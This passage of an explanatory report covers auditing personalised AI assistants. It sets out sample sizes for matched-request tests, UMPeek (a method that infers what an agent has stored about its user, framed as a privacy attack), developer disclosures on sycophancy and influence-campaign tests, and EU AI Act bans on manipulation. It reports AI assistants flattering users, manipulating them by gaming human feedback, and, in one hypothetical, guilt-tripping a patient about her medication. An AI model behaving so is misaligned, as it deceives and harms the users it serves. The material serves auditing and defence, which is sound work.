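$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha}+z_{\beta})^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates. The value of $z_{\alpha}$ is 1.96 for a test at the 5% level, which means that 5% of such audits would show a difference even if none existed. The value of $z_{\beta}$ is 0.84 for 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The squared sum is about 7.85, the bracket is 0.2475 + 0.25 = 0.4975, and the denominator is 0.05² = 0.0025. The result is about 1,560 replies for each version, or 3,120 in total. Sending the requests by hand would take 52 hours at a minute each.

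Larger differences take far fewer replies to detect. Distinguishing 60% from 50% takes about 385 replies per version. A quick audit with 50 replies per version would usually miss both differences, so a finding of no bias means little without the sample size.

Matching can reduce the work. If some requests nearly always get the figure and others almost never do, the two versions of a request will usually get the same result. Let $D$ be the share of pairs in which the results differ, and $d$ the difference between the two rates:

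$$\text{pairs needed} = \frac{(z_{\alpha}+z_{\beta})^2\,(D-d^2)}{d^2}$$

When the two replies in a pair are unrelated, $D$ is 0.5 in this example and the formula again gives about 1,560 pairs. If only 20% of pairs differ, 620 pairs are enough. Both figures assume that each pair uses a different request. Sending one request 1,560 times would measure the difference precisely for that request but give almost no information about other requests.

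Testing many cues raises the chance of a false alarm. If an auditor tests 20 cues at the 5% level and none of them matters, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%, assuming the tests are independent. Testing each cue at the 0.25% level (5% divided by 20) brings that chance back to about 5%, but the auditor then needs about 2,970 replies for each version of each cue instead of 1,560.

Auditors also shouldn't stop testing as soon as a difference looks significant, because checking repeatedly makes a false positive more likely. It is safer to stop once the estimate is precise enough. The AI Security Institute has released a tool, optstop, that keeps testing where uncertainty is high and stops where estimates are precise or stable.

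### Working out a hidden user model from choices

Matched requests test only the cues that the auditor thought of. *Inferring Hidden User Models* (September 2026) describes UMPeek, a method meant to discover what a personalised agent has stored about its user. The paper presents it as a privacy attack that someone dealing with the agent, such as a business taking a booking, could carry out without seeing the agent's memory. An auditor could use it on an account of their own.

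UMPeek looks for choices that the request left to the agent. In the paper's example, someone asks an agent for a restaurant without mentioning diet, and the agent recommends vegetarian places. This suggests that the agent has stored a dietary preference for the user, but it might have chosen those restaurants for their reviews. UMPeek therefore repeats the request, then changes the task, for example by asking the agent to arrange catering. If the agent picks vegetarian food again, that supports the stored-preference explanation. If it picks a meat-heavy menu when nobody asked for meat, UMPeek drops that explanation.

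The score is an F1 score, which here works out as

$$F_1 = \frac{2M}{R+S}$$

where $R$ is the number of facts the agent was using, $S$ is the number of claims UMPeek makes, and $M$ is the number that match. If the agent has four facts about Anna and UMPeek makes five claims, three of them right, the score is 6 / 9, or 0.67.

Across four benchmarks and three memory systems, UMPeek scored 0.619 on average, while the best of seven earlier methods scored 0.100. Much of UMPeek's advantage came from choosing each request based on earlier answers. On a smaller set of cases, UMPeek scored 0.651, while a fixed list of about as many requests scored 0.281.

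The researchers also tested UMPeek and the alternatives on three commercial memory services, from Google, Amazon and Mem0. With at most three requests per case, UMPeek averaged 0.500, compared with 0.180 for the best alternative. On Amazon's service, one alternative was about as good as UMPeek at predicting which option the agent would choose, but far worse at identifying the stored fact behind the choice.

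Each service was tested on only 20 cases, and on Google's service the intervals for UMPeek and the methods compared with it overlapped. The user histories were synthetic. The researchers tested only facts they had already confirmed the service had kept, so the 0.500 doesn't measure how much of Anna's information a service retains or how much of it an outsider could recover. The scoring compared words, so it may have rejected correct claims that were worded differently.

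Unlike the attacker, an auditor can send the same requests from an account with no history. If that account also gets vegetarian recommendations, they are the agent's default. The researchers used a similar comparison as a defence, withholding choices that changed when they removed the personal information. This cut UMPeek's average score to 0.187 but made the agents less useful, because the withheld choices were the personalised ones.

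### What developers disclose

Developers could answer many of these questions, because they have the logs, system prompts and activations. Their system cards cover some related subjects. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 summarises tests of user wellbeing, mental health, bias and political even-handedness, with results broadly similar to those of Claude Opus 5. In multi-turn tests, the model did worse than Opus 5 on influence operations and on tracking and surveillance. Another test measured how well a version with reduced safety training could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. The card for Fable 5.2 also has a section on such campaigns, according to the contents list in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

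Anna is concerned about whether the assistant influences *her*, whereas in an influence campaign someone uses the model to influence other people. A model could refuse to help every propagandist and still flatter its own users.

Developers set out the dangers they test for before release in safety frameworks, which differ in how they treat persuasion. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked by its Preparedness Framework and said it would handle the risk in other ways. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework.

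OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reported in August 2025 that sycophantic replies in a sample of real use had fallen by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users, compared with GPT-4o. This evidence comes from logs, which outsiders can't easily get. But users can't work out from a relative fall how often they will still get a sycophantic reply. If 10% of GPT-4o's replies had been sycophantic, about 3% of GPT-5's would be.

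Age prediction is the clearest case of a developer publicly saying that it models users. OpenAI said in January 2026 that ChatGPT estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18, using signals such as the account's age and the times of day when it is active. To judge such a system, an outsider would need to know how many adults it treats as children and how many children it misses.

Anna could not learn from any of these disclosures what her assistant assumes about her or how often it is wrong. Developers could more usefully publish the over-inference rate in ordinary replies, which averaged 42% in the test of twelve models described earlier, and the results of the same safety tests with saved memories on and off. They could also show users what the model assumes about them, as the Harvard dashboard did. Moore and colleagues recommend that companies share anonymised records of harm,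 including borderline cases, with independent researchers. Their own recruitment would mostly have missed such borderline cases.

### What an audit would have to show under EU law

The European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative AI systems outright. The ban has applied since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Article 5 covers subliminal techniques and purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both require more than a suspicious transcript:

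| What the law requires | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|
| A subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique | Replies from the product, graded by people who don't know what the auditor suspects |
| Or exploitation of a listed vulnerability | Matched requests that vary the user's age, disability or circumstances |
| Material distortion of behaviour, as the system's aim or its effect | A randomised trial that measures what people understood and what they chose |
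| Significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it | Financial losses, medical outcomes or similar records |

The first ban also requires that the distortion impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. This depends on what would have happened without the technique, so a trial is the most direct evidence.

Suppose an assistant tells Anna that stopping her tablets would prove she doesn't care about her daughter's sacrifices. An auditor could show that this is manipulative, and a trial could show that it makes patients less likely to stop. But if the tablets are good for them, significant harm would be hard to show, and the ban might not apply. The case would be stronger if the assistant said the same thing about a useless and expensive supplement. The first ban protects everyone, including people like Anna, whose worry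 is not itself a listed vulnerability.

An auditor doesn't need to prove that the company meant to cause harm. In its February 2025 guidelines, the European Commission says the ban can cover a system that learned to manipulate from its training data or by gaming human feedback. It adds that a company is less likely to have broken the ban if it took proper precautions against incidental manipulation. An auditor who finds manipulation should also ask what tests the company ran before release.

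A different set of rules applies to the most capable general-purpose models, whose developers must assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025 to help developers comply, names harmful manipulation as one of four such risks. This risk covers distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions, including through personalised targeting. Persuasion trials with thousands of people would provide much stronger evidence of it than one patient's conversation, particularly if they vary what the model knows about each person. The trials should include the commercial version with its memory switched on.
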